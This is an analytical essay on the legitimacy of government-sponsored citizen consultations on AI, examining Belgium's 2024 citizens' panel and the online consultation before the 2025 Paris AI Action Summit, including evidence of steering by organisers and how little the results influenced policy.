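# Citizen consultations on AI run by governments and summits, and their claims to legitimacy

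## What does a government's sponsorship add to a citizen consultation on AI, and what does it put at risk?

In a citizen consultation, a public body asks members of the public for their views on a policy matter. In the past few years, these consultations have begun to cover artificial intelligence. Belgium consulted a panel of 60 citizens on AI during its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, and an online consultation before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was open to anyone.

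The sponsor of a consultation commissions it, sets its question and receives its results. A government sponsor usually also makes the policy under discussion, and much of the argument over these consultations stems from this dual role.

### Two ways of asking

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their view. Organisers usually choose participants by lot (sortition), with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.

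Taiwan's government consulted citizens in 2024, when deepfaked scam advertisements were spreading online. According to Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, officials sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about the problem, then chose 447 people who statistically matched the wider population. They deliberated at tables of ten, and participants had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go further. AI software only facilitated. Although the phone numbers were random, the people who received the message decided for themselves whether to reply. Quotas can correct for the resulting differences in age and region, but they do much less to correct for differences in interest in the subject or trust in the government.

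Discussion separates a mini-public from an opinion poll. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, explains the appeal by comparing the panel to a mirror, because random selection makes it resemble the public, and to a filter, because balanced information and argument turn raw opinions into considered ones. Together, these features support the claim that the panel's conclusions are what the public would think if it had the time and the information.

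An open online consultation is a web platform where anyone may submit proposals or vote on them. Participating takes a few minutes, and the organisers count the votes and group the proposals by theme. Such a platform can turn up ideas that no official had thought of, but it cannot show what the population thinks, because participants choose themselves. Fifty thousand votes would represent only the people who heard about the site and cared enough to visit, including any members a campaign group sent there.

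Some sponsors combine an open platform with panels chosen by lot. The EU institutions did this in the Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, which Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cite in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

### Input, throughput and output

Scholars of the European Union distinguish kinds of legitimacy in terms that also apply to consultations, with some adjustment. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, took two terms from Fritz Scharpf's earlier work and added a third. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, and output legitimacy comes from policies that work for them. Throughput legitimacy, Schmidt's addition, comes from governing with the people in the process between the two, and depends on whether procedures are effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive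 and open to consultation.

For a single consultation, input legitimacy is the claim that the right people had a fair chance to take part. Throughput legitimacy is the claim that the process was fair, informed and not steered. Output legitimacy is the claim that the results served the public and made a difference.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether hospitals may let an AI system decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. It writes to 10,000 households at random, picks 50 people from those who reply, and pays them to meet over three weekends. Input covers who could take part, including whether the address list missed people without a fixed home and whether night-shift workers and carers could come. Throughput covers how the weekends were run, including who wrote the briefing and whether the panel heard from a nurse who distrusts the system as well as from the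 engineer who built it. Output covers whether the panel influenced the decision and whether patients benefited, and either can easily happen without the other. The ministry might follow the panel's advice and find that patients fare worse. Or it might adopt a rule that helps patients but that it had drafted before the first weekend, without any influence from the panel.

Schmidt argues that effective policy can partly make up for thin participation, and strong participation can partly make up for ineffective policy. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure damages the legitimacy that both provide. For example, if a newspaper finds that the vendor of the triage software wrote the briefing, few people will care how carefully the ministry selected participants by lottery.

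Schmidt was writing about how the EU governs as a whole, where input comes mainly through elections. A ministry that consults citizens on a rule is arguably doing something closer to throughput. If so, a government that holds a consultation to make up for a weak mandate is relying on the one kind of legitimacy that, on Schmidt's account, does this badly.

### What public authority supplies

In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that citizens' assemblies need official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results, and that only public authorities can provide these. In the invented case, funding brings in a wider range of people, because paid participants can afford to give up three weekends. Official standing gets the hospital regulator to attend and answer questions. The commitment matters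 most, because the ministry can promise beforehand to answer every recommendation in public and can then change the rule, whereas a charity running the same consultation could only write to the ministry.

Government sponsorship makes the most difference when the citizens' task is to constrain officials. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could meet before any emergency and set limits within which officials may later respond quickly. These limits hold only if someone with authority over the officials adopts them.

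AI companies have run consultations too. Landemore credits Anthropic's 2023 exercise, which drew principles for a model from roughly 1,000 Americans, but notes that a small internal team with a few outside advisers wrote the constitution the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that better procedure can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot show why the company should be the one deciding. An elected government can at least partly justify its authority to decide.

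Landemore does not assume that governments will use this advantage. The same essay says that no government is moving fast enough, or has the will or standing, to organise a worldwide consultation alone, and it proposes to start with the companies. Their chatbots would ask users everywhere what they want from AI and produce an interim draft within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would contribute to a final global assembly. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene that assembly so that the companies do not end up controlling the process they started. The plan brings in public authority late, although the early results most need someone to vouch for them.

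### What the sponsor controls

The ministry that can act on the panel's answer also has a policy to defend. It may already have announced the triage system or signed the contract for it. It chooses the question and the date, and either chooses the experts or hires the firm that chooses them.

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) describe a European Commission consultation on virtual worlds, a subject related to AI. In 2023 the Commission brought together 150 citizens and asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", but not whether anyone should develop them. A director from Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film about the company's industrial metaverse without presenting a critical view alongside it. Petit and Oleart also say that the topics of the Commission's panels depended on which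 policy files were open and which departments were willing to cooperate.

Petit and Oleart call the result citizenwashing, the charge that a consultation lends public approval to a policy already settled. This is hard to prove from a panel's conclusions alone, because citizens who thought hard and came to agree with the government will write much the same recommendations as citizens whom the organisers steered there. Petit and Oleart accept that some narrowing of the topic is unavoidable and that agreement with existing policy is no fault in itself. They object that the design produced agreement with a policy that technology companies had already lobbied to shape. Telling these cases apart requires examining the throughput, including the briefing papers, the speakers and the wording of the question.

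The sponsor can also ignore the recommendations. According to the handbook chapter *Mini-Publics and Deliberative Democracy*, people mostly treat mini-publics as consultative bodies, in both theory and practice. A minister may therefore set the report aside or quote only the recommendations that suit the ministry. Open platforms have the same weakness. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam draw on the Obama administration and Singapore to warn that online participation can generate plenty of engagement without real influence unless an institution has committed itself to the outcome.

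The Effective Altruism Forum post also proposes that assemblies review, after the event, whether institutions acted legitimately. State sponsorship looks like a clear handicap for this task, because a government sponsoring a review of its own conduct would be choosing the witnesses.

### Why should anyone else accept the answer of fifty people?

Suppose the ministry avoids these problems by giving a balanced briefing and asking an open question, and the minister promises to adopt whatever the 50 participants decide. Lafont objects to this arrangement too. On Lafont's view, people govern themselves when they can endorse the laws they live under, for reasons that others have given them and that they can accept. Three weekends of discussion give those reasons only to the participants, and everyone else just receives their decision.

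Lafont rejects two defences, one of which is that the panel should decide because deliberation improves its judgment. If the aim is better judgment, there is no obvious reason to insist on a cross-section of the public. Experts might do better, and so might a group that excluded anyone with a bias, as lawyers do when they select a jury. And if the public's unfiltered opinion deserves no hearing, it is hard to say why the public should vote in elections.

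The other defence is that citizens should trust the panel because its members are people like them. But the panel is supposed to change its members' minds. A woman who opposes AI triage might learn that most of the 50 members opposed it when they arrived and favoured it when they left. She cannot know whether she would have changed her mind too. If she must comply anyway, Lafont says, she is deferring blindly.

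Defenders of mini-publics have a good reply, which a Japanese case supports. In 2011, when the government was considering privatised pensions, a Deliberative Poll put the idea to a random sample of people, who answered a questionnaire, spent a weekend on balanced briefings and small-group discussion, and answered again. Support for the private scheme fell from 69% to 29% because, once participants understood the proposal, they did not want to carry the investment risk of their own retirement. People who were not in the room can weigh that reason for themselves, so they need not defer blindly. The government had to decide something, and ordinary polls would also have left nearly everyone out, while sampling people who had barely thought about the matter. Defenders add that citizens already live under the decisions of legislators they never meet, and that panel members, unlike career politicians,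 soon go back to ordinary life under the rules they proposed.

The reply holds only to the extent that the panel's reasons reach the public. If a ministry publishes 12 recommendations without explaining how the panel arrived at them, the woman in Lafont's example is no better off. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont proposes that mini-publics address the wider public first and politicians second, helping people sort through the mass of information and spot false claims. The objection doesn't strictly apply to an advisory panel on AI, since the panel decides nothing, but it becomes relevant again when a minister cites 50 people as proof that the public has agreed.

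### Conveners other than a national government

By September 2026 Landemore was proposing an assembly without a government behind it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that the development of the most powerful AI systems should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) argue that the race would continue anyway, because Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other the lead. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem that goes back to Rousseau. The hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but it escapes if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal.

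Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each government, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A government that puts the probability of its rival slowing at p expects 4p from slowing and 3 from racing, so it slows only if p is above three-quarters. Neither government has to be forced to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires both verification and a witness whom every party believes. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge by the labs' own risk thresholds, cannot be that witness for a rival government. A citizens' assembly might be, if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both labs and national governments.

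Unlike a state-sponsored panel, an independent assembly would not have its question or its experts chosen by a government with a stake in the AI race. But it would give up nearly everything that, according to the August essay, only public authorities can provide. Landemore and Tang can accept that loss because a witness has to be believed but not obeyed. Their argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and no witness can change that. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is one. Their case therefore depends on being right about how much Washington and Beijing value being ahead. Whoever funds an independent assembly would also be a kind of sponsor, with its own opinions.

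In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) object to global assemblies because there is no public authority "with teeth" at that level. Their evidence is an earlier global assembly on climate, which produced a declaration of seven broad one-sentence statements and, as far as they can tell, had little concrete effect beyond the experience of the people who took part. They would spend the money closer to where AI systems are used. They argue that residents know the local circumstances and can come to trust decisions they watch being made, and that residents' informal consent, or "social license", makes resistance to a system less likely. Assemblies chosen by lot would let residents weigh the trade-offs. Chwalisz founded an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, so the preference for them is unsurprising,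 but the point about enforcement does not depend on that preference.

The gain in authority is real but narrow. A city that runs a hospital can order it to follow residents' rule on AI triage, and residents can see within months whether it did. But the city has no say over how a company on another continent trains the model inside the system. A city council isn't a neutral convener either, because it too writes the question and may have bought the software. Verhulst and Chwalisz also propose assemblies on EU policy, either a series of national ones with a common question or a single one for the whole Union. These would have much of the reach that a city lacks, since the EU legislates for companies that sell AI in its market. But a likely sponsor would again be the European Commission, which wrote the question about virtual worlds.

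## Did Belgium's citizens' panel on AI form its own view, or was it steered?

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, so its ministers and diplomats chaired negotiations among the 27 member states. During those six months, its foreign ministry asked 60 citizens what they thought about AI. The ministry wasn't neutral, since the presidency wanted industry to digitise with the help of AI and had just concluded the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's new AI law.

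### Who took part

The main record of the panel is *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union. The citizens approved the chapters containing their views, and the organisers wrote the rest. A research company picked 16,200 addresses at random from a database of three million residents, and each address received a personal letter by post so that people without internet access could take part. In response, 1,170 people registered, a rate of 7.22%. (The website of FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, gives the number as 1,070.) The organisers then chose 60 of them by lot, with quotas for language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation and origin.

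The organisers gave extra weight to two groups. About a third of the places were for people aged 16 to 24, because Belgians could vote in European elections from the age of 16 for the first time that year, and because children under 16 have no vote. The organisers also thought AI would affect the young most, according to *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024). People in poorer circumstances, who are less inclined to join citizens' panels, got half of the invitations.

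That second correction only partly worked. In the final panel, 28 of the 60 members (47%) had a higher-education qualification, against a target of 41%. Only ten (17%) had no education beyond lower secondary school, against a target of 22%. Members who completed the panel received 320 euros for the six days. The organisers also arranged childcare, and hotel rooms for people who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels. Only three people dropped out.

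### Three weekends at the Egmont Palace

The organisers asked the panel how it viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities the technology brought for society, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They asked for a "vision" rather than recommendations because they expected detailed advice to go out of date quickly.

The foreign minister opened the first weekend, in February. The citizens then watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields from healthcare to defence, and experts answered their questions the next day. In March they split into small groups to discuss themes they had chosen themselves, and questioned Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation. In April another set of experts commented on the drafts before the citizens finished them and voted.

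The panel adopted nine key messages almost unanimously. The organisers published the dissenters' reasons but not the vote counts. One member thought that making polluters pay would mainly punish research and development. Others doubted that the panel knew enough about the economy to deliver a message on it. One man agreed with the message on human involvement in AI decisions but abstained because he had hardly been able to join the debate. FPS Foreign Affairs later described the dissent as "3 minor comments", which seems too dismissive, at least of the last one. The near-unanimity is also a little weaker as evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the citizens voted on whether to put each message in the report, and a member with doubts about the details could reasonably vote yes.

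### Why did trust in AI rise?

Participants filled in the same questionnaire at the start and at the end, scoring statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and the belief that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

The organisers call the first change a rise of 26%, but their figures don't give that result. Trust rose by 1.2 points from a starting score of 2.6, which is an increase of 46%, or 30% of the four-point range of the 1-to-5 scale. The change is large on either measure.

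The cause of the change is harder to establish. People might have warmed to AI between February and April because of the news, or because they had started using it at home. The three dropouts explain very little, since even if all of them had given trust the lowest possible score, their departure would have raised the average by less than 0.1. A control group would have dealt with most of the other explanations, and the organisers could have drawn one from the 1,110 people who had registered but not won a place. If those people had answered the same questionnaire on the same dates, the difference between the two groups' changes would have been a fair estimate of the panel's effect.

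Even that comparison could not distinguish learning from steering, because both would result from attending the panel. To tell the two apart, the organisers would have had to assign members at random to different speakers and see whether their opinions diverged.

Some of the other answers are reasons for caution about who took part and what the scores mean. The statement that AI has many useful applications already averaged 4.9 before the panel began. If all 60 people answered, at least 51 gave it the top score. That may reflect who chose to reply, but without a comparable survey of the population it is impossible to say how unusual such enthusiasm was. The score on jobs is also odd, because hardly anyone agreed by the end that AI threatens employment, yet the same people adopted a text that warns of rising unemployment, lower pay and "the threat to many professions".

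Members' trust in politics hardly changed, going from 2.8 to 3.0 for politics in general and from 3.5 to 3.4 for the European institutions. The panel did not win its members over to the EU, if the ministry had hoped it would.

### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart make the same charge against the Belgian panel as they do against the European panel on virtual worlds. It consists of two accusations, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the panel's design brought the members' input into line with dominant political and business interests, and the second is that the sponsor never seriously meant to use that input.

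Petit and Oleart's evidence for the accusation of steering comes mostly from attending the panel. They were there for all three weekends, took field notes, interviewed organisers, talked to facilitators and participants, and classified the experts by employer. They could follow only the French-speaking working groups, although 35 of the 60 members spoke Dutch. They consider this a limited problem because much of the work took place in plenary sessions with interpretation, and similar arguments came up in both languages. That is plausible for the arguments but less reassuring about facilitation, since the plenaries would have revealed little about whether moderators steered the Dutch-speaking tables or ran them scrupulously.

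Their first complaint is that the set questions assumed AI would go on developing in Europe, and that the organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. This framing let the panel discuss how to develop AI but made it hard to discuss whether to. The members got no briefing papers, but they did get a list of books, films and television series. It included a book by Microsoft's president, another by the head of its AI division, *Black Mirror* and *Blade Runner 2049*.

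Petit and Oleart also object to the choice of experts. They found that the more than 40 experts came mostly from research, consulting and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. A presidency text republished by IEU Monitoring (2024) lists civil society among the speakers' backgrounds. But the acknowledgements in the Belgian Presidency's report support Petit and Oleart, since they list two Microsoft employees and one from Agoria, an industry group, but no trade union or digital rights organisation. A third Microsoft employee sat on the committee that oversaw the process. The nearest thing to civil society may be AI4Belgium, which the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes as a coalition of public, private, academic and civil society bodies. Its representative also worked for a federal ministry.

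After a talk on AI in defence, a participant pointed out that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator cut the participant off and turned to someone else, although the expert later briefly acknowledged the point. The interruption could have been clumsy timekeeping, but a second incident is more serious. The organisers thought the citizens had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the line-up of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. According to Petit and Oleart, no expert had directly attacked AI until then, so the organisers were correcting the citizens' opinions rather than a bias in the programme.

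The members filled in the survey's second questionnaire after hearing from speakers whom the organisers had chosen partly to make the members less negative. Nobody can now tell whether the rise in trust came mainly from those speakers, from the demonstrations or from the members' own discussions.

The organisers had reasons for their other choices, some of them good. They began with what the citizens thought and felt, because an opening lecture on AI would have imposed a framework on the discussion. The citizens picked the themes, and the experts responded to points they raised. Petit and Oleart think this left the members without a shared understanding of AI until the demonstrations supplied one. They have a point, because a demonstration also imposes a framework. Someone who watches a program read a medical scan learns that it works, but not who labelled the training images or what happens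 to the radiographer. Still, the choice looks more like a mistake than a plan, since organisers intent on controlling the panel's opinions would probably not have let it choose its own themes.

### Does the panel's own text fit the charge?

If the organisers tried to steer the citizens towards the interests of large technology companies, they had little success. The panel wrote that monopolies in AI are unsustainable and can endanger democracy, and it named OpenAI as an example of the concentration of power outside Europe. It suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining and called universal basic income "a valid avenue". It wanted the EU to be able to inspect the data used to train AI models, and to force companies that break its rules to take their systems off the market.

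A majority of the panel supported applying the polluter-pays principle to AI, though the panel cared even more about whether a system's benefits justified its environmental impact. A medical system that uses a lot of energy might be acceptable, for example, while the supplier of a useless application would pay a penalty. Petit and Oleart write that the panel's economic proposals gave little attention to social and environmental implications. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's text, which devotes one message to AI's environmental footprint and another to the future of work.

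Other passages fit their account better. The panel called for much more investment, looser rules on public investment in AI, and the promotion of firms such as the chip-equipment maker ASML as European champions. It proposed taxing only the profits from AI, to avoid holding back business growth. It never asked whether Europe should forgo some uses of AI out of caution about the technology as a whole, and a participant's poem in the introduction includes the line "a world without AI is gone". Many Belgians might have said the same without the organisers' influence.

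The text is weakest on economic power, where the citizens were most critical. They added a disclaimer that they had not reached "a fully developed vision" and asked for a separate panel on the subject. One member said they were less informed about it. A trade unionist or a competition lawyer could have helped, so the gaps in the list of experts were more damaging than anything the speakers said. The nine messages also omit the danger of ageism in the data behind AI systems. AGE Platform Europe (2024), which campaigns for older people, raised it at the closing event, when the panel had already finished its work.

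There is some outside evidence that the Belgian organisers did not dictate the citizens' messages. Davies (2024), who attended the launch, notes in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that many of the messages resemble the findings of the People's Panel on AI, held in November 2023 without the Belgian government's involvement. However, Davies's organisation ran that earlier panel, so the comparison is not independent, and both panels met during the same public debate about ChatGPT, which could also explain the resemblance.

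The ministry also admitted, unusually for a sponsor, that there was "still some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act. The admission appears in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), a press release for the closing event on 25 May. The citizens wanted more attention to AI's environmental impact, and they were surprised that the Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as low risk. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the three firms that ran the panel, adds that the citizens were stricter than the Act on keeping humans involved in decisions.

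A government that only wanted approval for its law would probably have left this out. But the presidency risked very little by admitting it. Ministers had given the Act final approval on 21 May, four days before the event, and Michel, who had answered the panel's questions in March, called it a "significant milestone", as The Next Web's *EU's AI Act set to enter force next month* (2024) reported.

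On balance, the citizens seem to have formed their own views within limits the organisers set. There is good evidence that the organisers narrowed the discussion, and they were wrong to change the speakers late. But what the panel wrote contradicts the stronger claim that it ended up endorsing existing policy on behalf of big technology companies.

### Did anyone act on the nine messages?

The second accusation, that nobody intended to use the results, depends on what happened next. The panel could not influence the AI Act, because the EU institutions had agreed on it on 9 December 2023, before the invitations went out. Its stated aim was to influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, a short statement of priorities, and Belgium's own positions on AI. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Wetherall-Grujić that it would be "an amazing success" if the agenda took the findings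 into account, or if a later presidency held a citizens' assembly. A later assembly would show that other governments liked the format, but not that anyone had listened to these 60 people about AI.

The European Council (2024), made up mainly of the member states' heads of state or government, adopted the agenda on 27 June, a month after the panel reported. The agenda mentions AI once, in a list of 13 sectors and technologies in which the EU intends to build its own capacity. Some of its more general passages overlap with the nine messages. The European Council's *Outline* (2024), an internal paper that leaked with the date 9 April in its file name, can be used to check whether the overlap came from the panel, because it was written before the panel's last weekend.

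| The panel's message | Closest passage in the adopted agenda | Already in the April outline? |
|---|---|---|
| AI should help workers, not replace them | Good jobs and a larger workforce, without reference to AI | Yes, on the workforce |
| Teach people of all ages to deal with AI | Investment in skills and education throughout life | Yes |
| Curb monopolies and rethink taxation | Fair competition, but no tax on AI | Yes, on competition |
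| Fund research and keep talent in Europe | Support for research and efforts to retain talent | Yes, in similar terms |
| Count AI's environmental footprint | None | No |
| Treat deepfakes as a high risk | Action against disinformation, and a line on the responsibility of "tech giants" | Yes, on disinformation |
| Invest in AI and defend European values | Capacity in AI, and protection of EU values | Yes |
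| Lead the way to global agreements on AI | Leadership on global challenges in general | Yes, in general terms |
| Keep humans involved in AI decisions | None | No |

The agenda therefore matches the panel's views mostly on points EU leaders had already decided. It includes none of the panel's more specific requests, such as counting AI's footprint or keeping humans in the loop. Even the panel's slogan, "Leave no one behind", was a heading in the April outline. The citizens may have picked it up from the officials around them, but the phrase is so common in politics that they could easily have known it already.

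The only addition that might seem to come from the panel is a line calling on technology giants to take responsibility for protecting democratic debate online. It was not in the April outline or in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Strategic Agenda 2024-2029* (2024), which is dated 12 June, more than two weeks after the panel presented its results. Someone added it in the final fortnight, and nothing connects it to the panel. Belgium may have used the citizens' work in private discussions about the agenda, but neither the drafts nor the final text shows it.

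According to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the prime minister told the citizens at the closing event that "it is up to us to continue the work" and invited them to his office to discuss their vision. A senior European Commission official said the report would be useful to the next Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, found that some of the panel's points were already in the Act but that the panel's ideas on education were new.

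Neither of the ministry's accounts of the panel records whether the meeting with the prime minister took place, or names a Belgian position that changed as a result. Belgium did set up new bodies to advise on AI that May, the month the citizens reported. The committee that advises the federal government on AI policy has no seats for citizens; the OECD describes its members as coming from public authorities, universities, regulators and industry.

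The organisers had also described the vision as a message to society and not only to politicians, so it could have had some influence without help from ministers. But very few journalists came to the weekends, and the citizens complained in their introduction about the Belgian media's lack of interest. The timing also made official follow-up harder, because Belgium voted in national and European elections about two weeks after the closing event and its presidency ended on 30 June.

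## Whom did the Paris summit consultation speak for, and did the summit listen?

An online consultation on AI opened less than three months after Belgium's presidency ended. It was part of the preparations for the AI Action Summit, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair. The consultation had 11,661 participants who cast about ten votes each, while the Belgian panel had 60 members who met for six days.

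### The organisers and their supporters

Five organisations launched the consultation: Sciences Po, a university in Paris; the AI & Society Institute, a research institute at the École normale supérieure; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; the French Digital Council, which advises the government; and Make.org, which supplied the platform. According to the announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024), they acted "in partnership with the French Presidency".

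The organisers put the question to the public, and the presidency's summit team was to receive the answers. Officials were therefore less involved in the process than in Belgium, where the foreign ministry itself had commissioned the panel. The organisers promised to analyse the proposals and present them to the summit's working groups, but they could not make those groups act, and nobody had a duty to reply.

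Make.org asked participants *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) and published the results in a full report under that title. Like the questions in Belgium, this one assumes that AI will continue to develop. Participants could ignore that assumption because the platform was open, and 14 of the proposals called for a complete stop to the use of AI.

The supporters included AXA, an insurance company, and Capgemini, a consulting firm that helps other companies adopt AI. The project page also lists Fathom, but it does not state what any of them contributed. The results page includes a proposal about training workers to use AI from a participant named "Axa", who may or may not have been the insurer. Only 45% agreed with the proposal and 38% disagreed, so the company gained little if the proposal was its own.

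The layout of Make.org's report is a better reason for concern about steering. Each group of citizens' ideas is followed by a "prospective synthesis", an essay based on outside research and official plans rather than the votes. In the chapter on AI's effects on society, for example, participants agreed that AI should be limited to specific uses and sectors. The essay that follows calls for investment in research and argues that strict regulation must be "aligned with these goals to pursue innovation and competitiveness". The voting was over by then, so these essays can't have influenced it, but a minister's adviser skimming the report could easily mistake them for what the citizens wanted.

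### From a proposal to a ranking

Participants could submit a proposal, usually a single sentence beginning "We need to", or vote on other people's. Make.org validated 502 of the 575 proposals it received, and its report gives no reasons for excluding the other 73. The results page lists a total of 649 proposals and the project page "more than 570", with no explanation of the difference.

Voters could agree with a proposal, disagree or stay neutral, and could also attach labels such as "Favourite", "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". The 121,325 votes come to 10.4 per participant, so the average person voted on about 2% of the validated proposals. The method for selecting which proposals each person saw therefore mattered a good deal, but the report does not describe it.

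Make.org then sorted the proposals by vote. Those with more than 60% in favour went into a "consensus zone", and those with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into a "controversy zone". Make.org set aside proposals that more than 60% of voters opposed, and those on which more than 40% were neutral. Analysts removed borderline cases before grouping similar proposals into broader ideas. A proposal counted towards a popular idea only if more than 63% of votes were in favour. It counted towards a controversial idea only if less than 55% were in favour and more than 20% were against, so a proposal with 58% in favour would have counted towards neither.

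The analysts identified 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. The most commonly proposed idea, using AI to make administrative procedures easier, accounts for 56 of the 502 proposals but is on the controversial list, so voters evidently disagreed about it.

The announcement gave 15 November 2024 as the closing date for the whole consultation, but the citizens' vote ended 11 days earlier, on 4 November.

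### Was it a global consultation?

The announcement invited people "Around the World" to take part, and The Future Society later described the participants as more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts "worldwide". Make.org's report and results page break down participation by age and gender but not by country or language, so they don't show how many of the 11,661 participants lived outside France.

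The limited indirect evidence suggests that most participants were French. The platform worked only in English and French, so people in Brazil or Indonesia who read neither language could not take part, although both countries' governments later signed the summit's final statement. The essays in the report discuss French teachers and French investment plans. Of the 18 proposals that the results page lists as most controversial, two still appear in French, and most of the first names attached to the others look French. This does not prove that the participants were mostly French, since people in dozens of countries speak the language, but organisers who had drawn a large response from abroad would have had good reason to publish the numbers.

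The total was also modest for a worldwide consultation. A later Make.org consultation on AI in French people's lives, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), drew 33,922 participants, almost three times as many.

The age figures have a similar problem. People aged 55 to 64 cast 24% of the votes but make up 16% of the comparison population, while people aged 35 to 44 cast 8% and make up 15%. The comparison figures come from INSEE, the French statistics office, so they describe France. The skew would be far larger compared with the world's population, which is much younger. People aged 16 to 24, who had about a third of the places on the Belgian panel, cast 11% of the votes in the Paris consultation.

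These are also shares of votes, not of people, so someone who voted 100 times had as much weight as ten average participants. Make.org did not publish how unevenly the votes were spread. The results are good evidence of what several thousand interested people, probably most of them in France, thought of the proposals they saw, but not of public opinion in France or worldwide.

### What a ranking by agreement rewards

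The four ideas at the top of the results page all call for oversight. Monitoring the expansion of AI and defining its role in society got 86% agreement, harmonising ethics and global governance got 85%, using AI to safeguard democracies got 84%, and strengthening legal frameworks got 81%. A proposal to ban AI got 44% agreement, with 38% against. Make.org listed it as controversial. A milder proposal, that people stop using AI, got 49% agreement, with 39% against.

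More people therefore supported a ban than opposed one, though the label "controversial" makes this easy to miss. The lead was small. If votes were spread evenly over the validated proposals, each received about 240, and the ban got roughly 106 votes in favour and 91 against, with the rest neutral. Even if the site's visitors were evenly divided, a lead of 15 votes could easily have come from chance differences in who saw the proposal.

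The high scores at the top are also hard to interpret, because people who want different laws can vote for the same proposal. A person who wants to ban AI can agree that its expansion needs monitoring, and so can the head of an AI company who hopes that light monitoring will prevent stricter laws. Ranking by agreement favours vague proposals like this one, because each added detail gives somebody a reason to vote against the proposal.

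Voters did not support every vague proposal, though. Only 32% agreed with a proposal to strengthen trust in AI and turn it into an ethical tool for everybody, and 53% disagreed. Some of the popular ideas were also fairly demanding. Participants agreed on restricting AI in education, recruitment and weapons. One popular idea included halting AI's development if the environmental harm became too great, although an outright ban did not win a consensus.

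The votes on public services show most clearly what the voters were weighing. Voters agreed with introducing AI gradually while keeping humans in their roles. They split 40% to 44% over using it as a "cost killer" in government offices, and 59% opposed bringing AI management tools into hospitals to save money. A government planning to automate its offices could learn more from those votes than from the 86% support for monitoring.

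Make.org openly favours consensus, saying on its project page that it looks for common ground on which people in a fragmented society can act together. It also published the percentages for and against each proposal it listed as most controversial, whereas the Belgian organisers published the dissenters' reasons without vote counts. The problem arises when someone presents only the popular proposals as the citizens' message and leaves out the disagreement.

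### The experts' recommendations

Alongside the citizens' vote, academics, research institutes and civil society organisations could submit written contributions on the summit's themes through a separate platform. The Future Society led this part and consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The specific recommendations, 15 proposed "deliverables" for the summit, came from this expert consultation.

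The recommendations fell into five areas. For global governance, the experts wanted an international scientific body for cooperation on AI risks. For safety standards, they proposed a public report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments, and risk thresholds that would trigger oversight. They also recommended a global AI education programme, an international task force on job disruption, and a "GreenAI Leaderboard" to compare the energy efficiency of AI systems. The fifth area covered uses of AI in the public interest, such as healthcare.

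Many of the deliverables address subjects the citizens raised. Some participants had asked for reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel, and limiting AI's environmental impact was a popular idea. But the citizens voted on one another's proposals, not on the deliverables. Someone who voted to reduce the energy use of data centres might think a leaderboard is a weak way to do it. The experts' recommendations therefore rest on the judgment of about 200 people with relevant knowledge, which is a respectable basis. The more than 10,000 citizens can be said to support only the broad themes of those recommendations.

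### How much does a score of 55% show?

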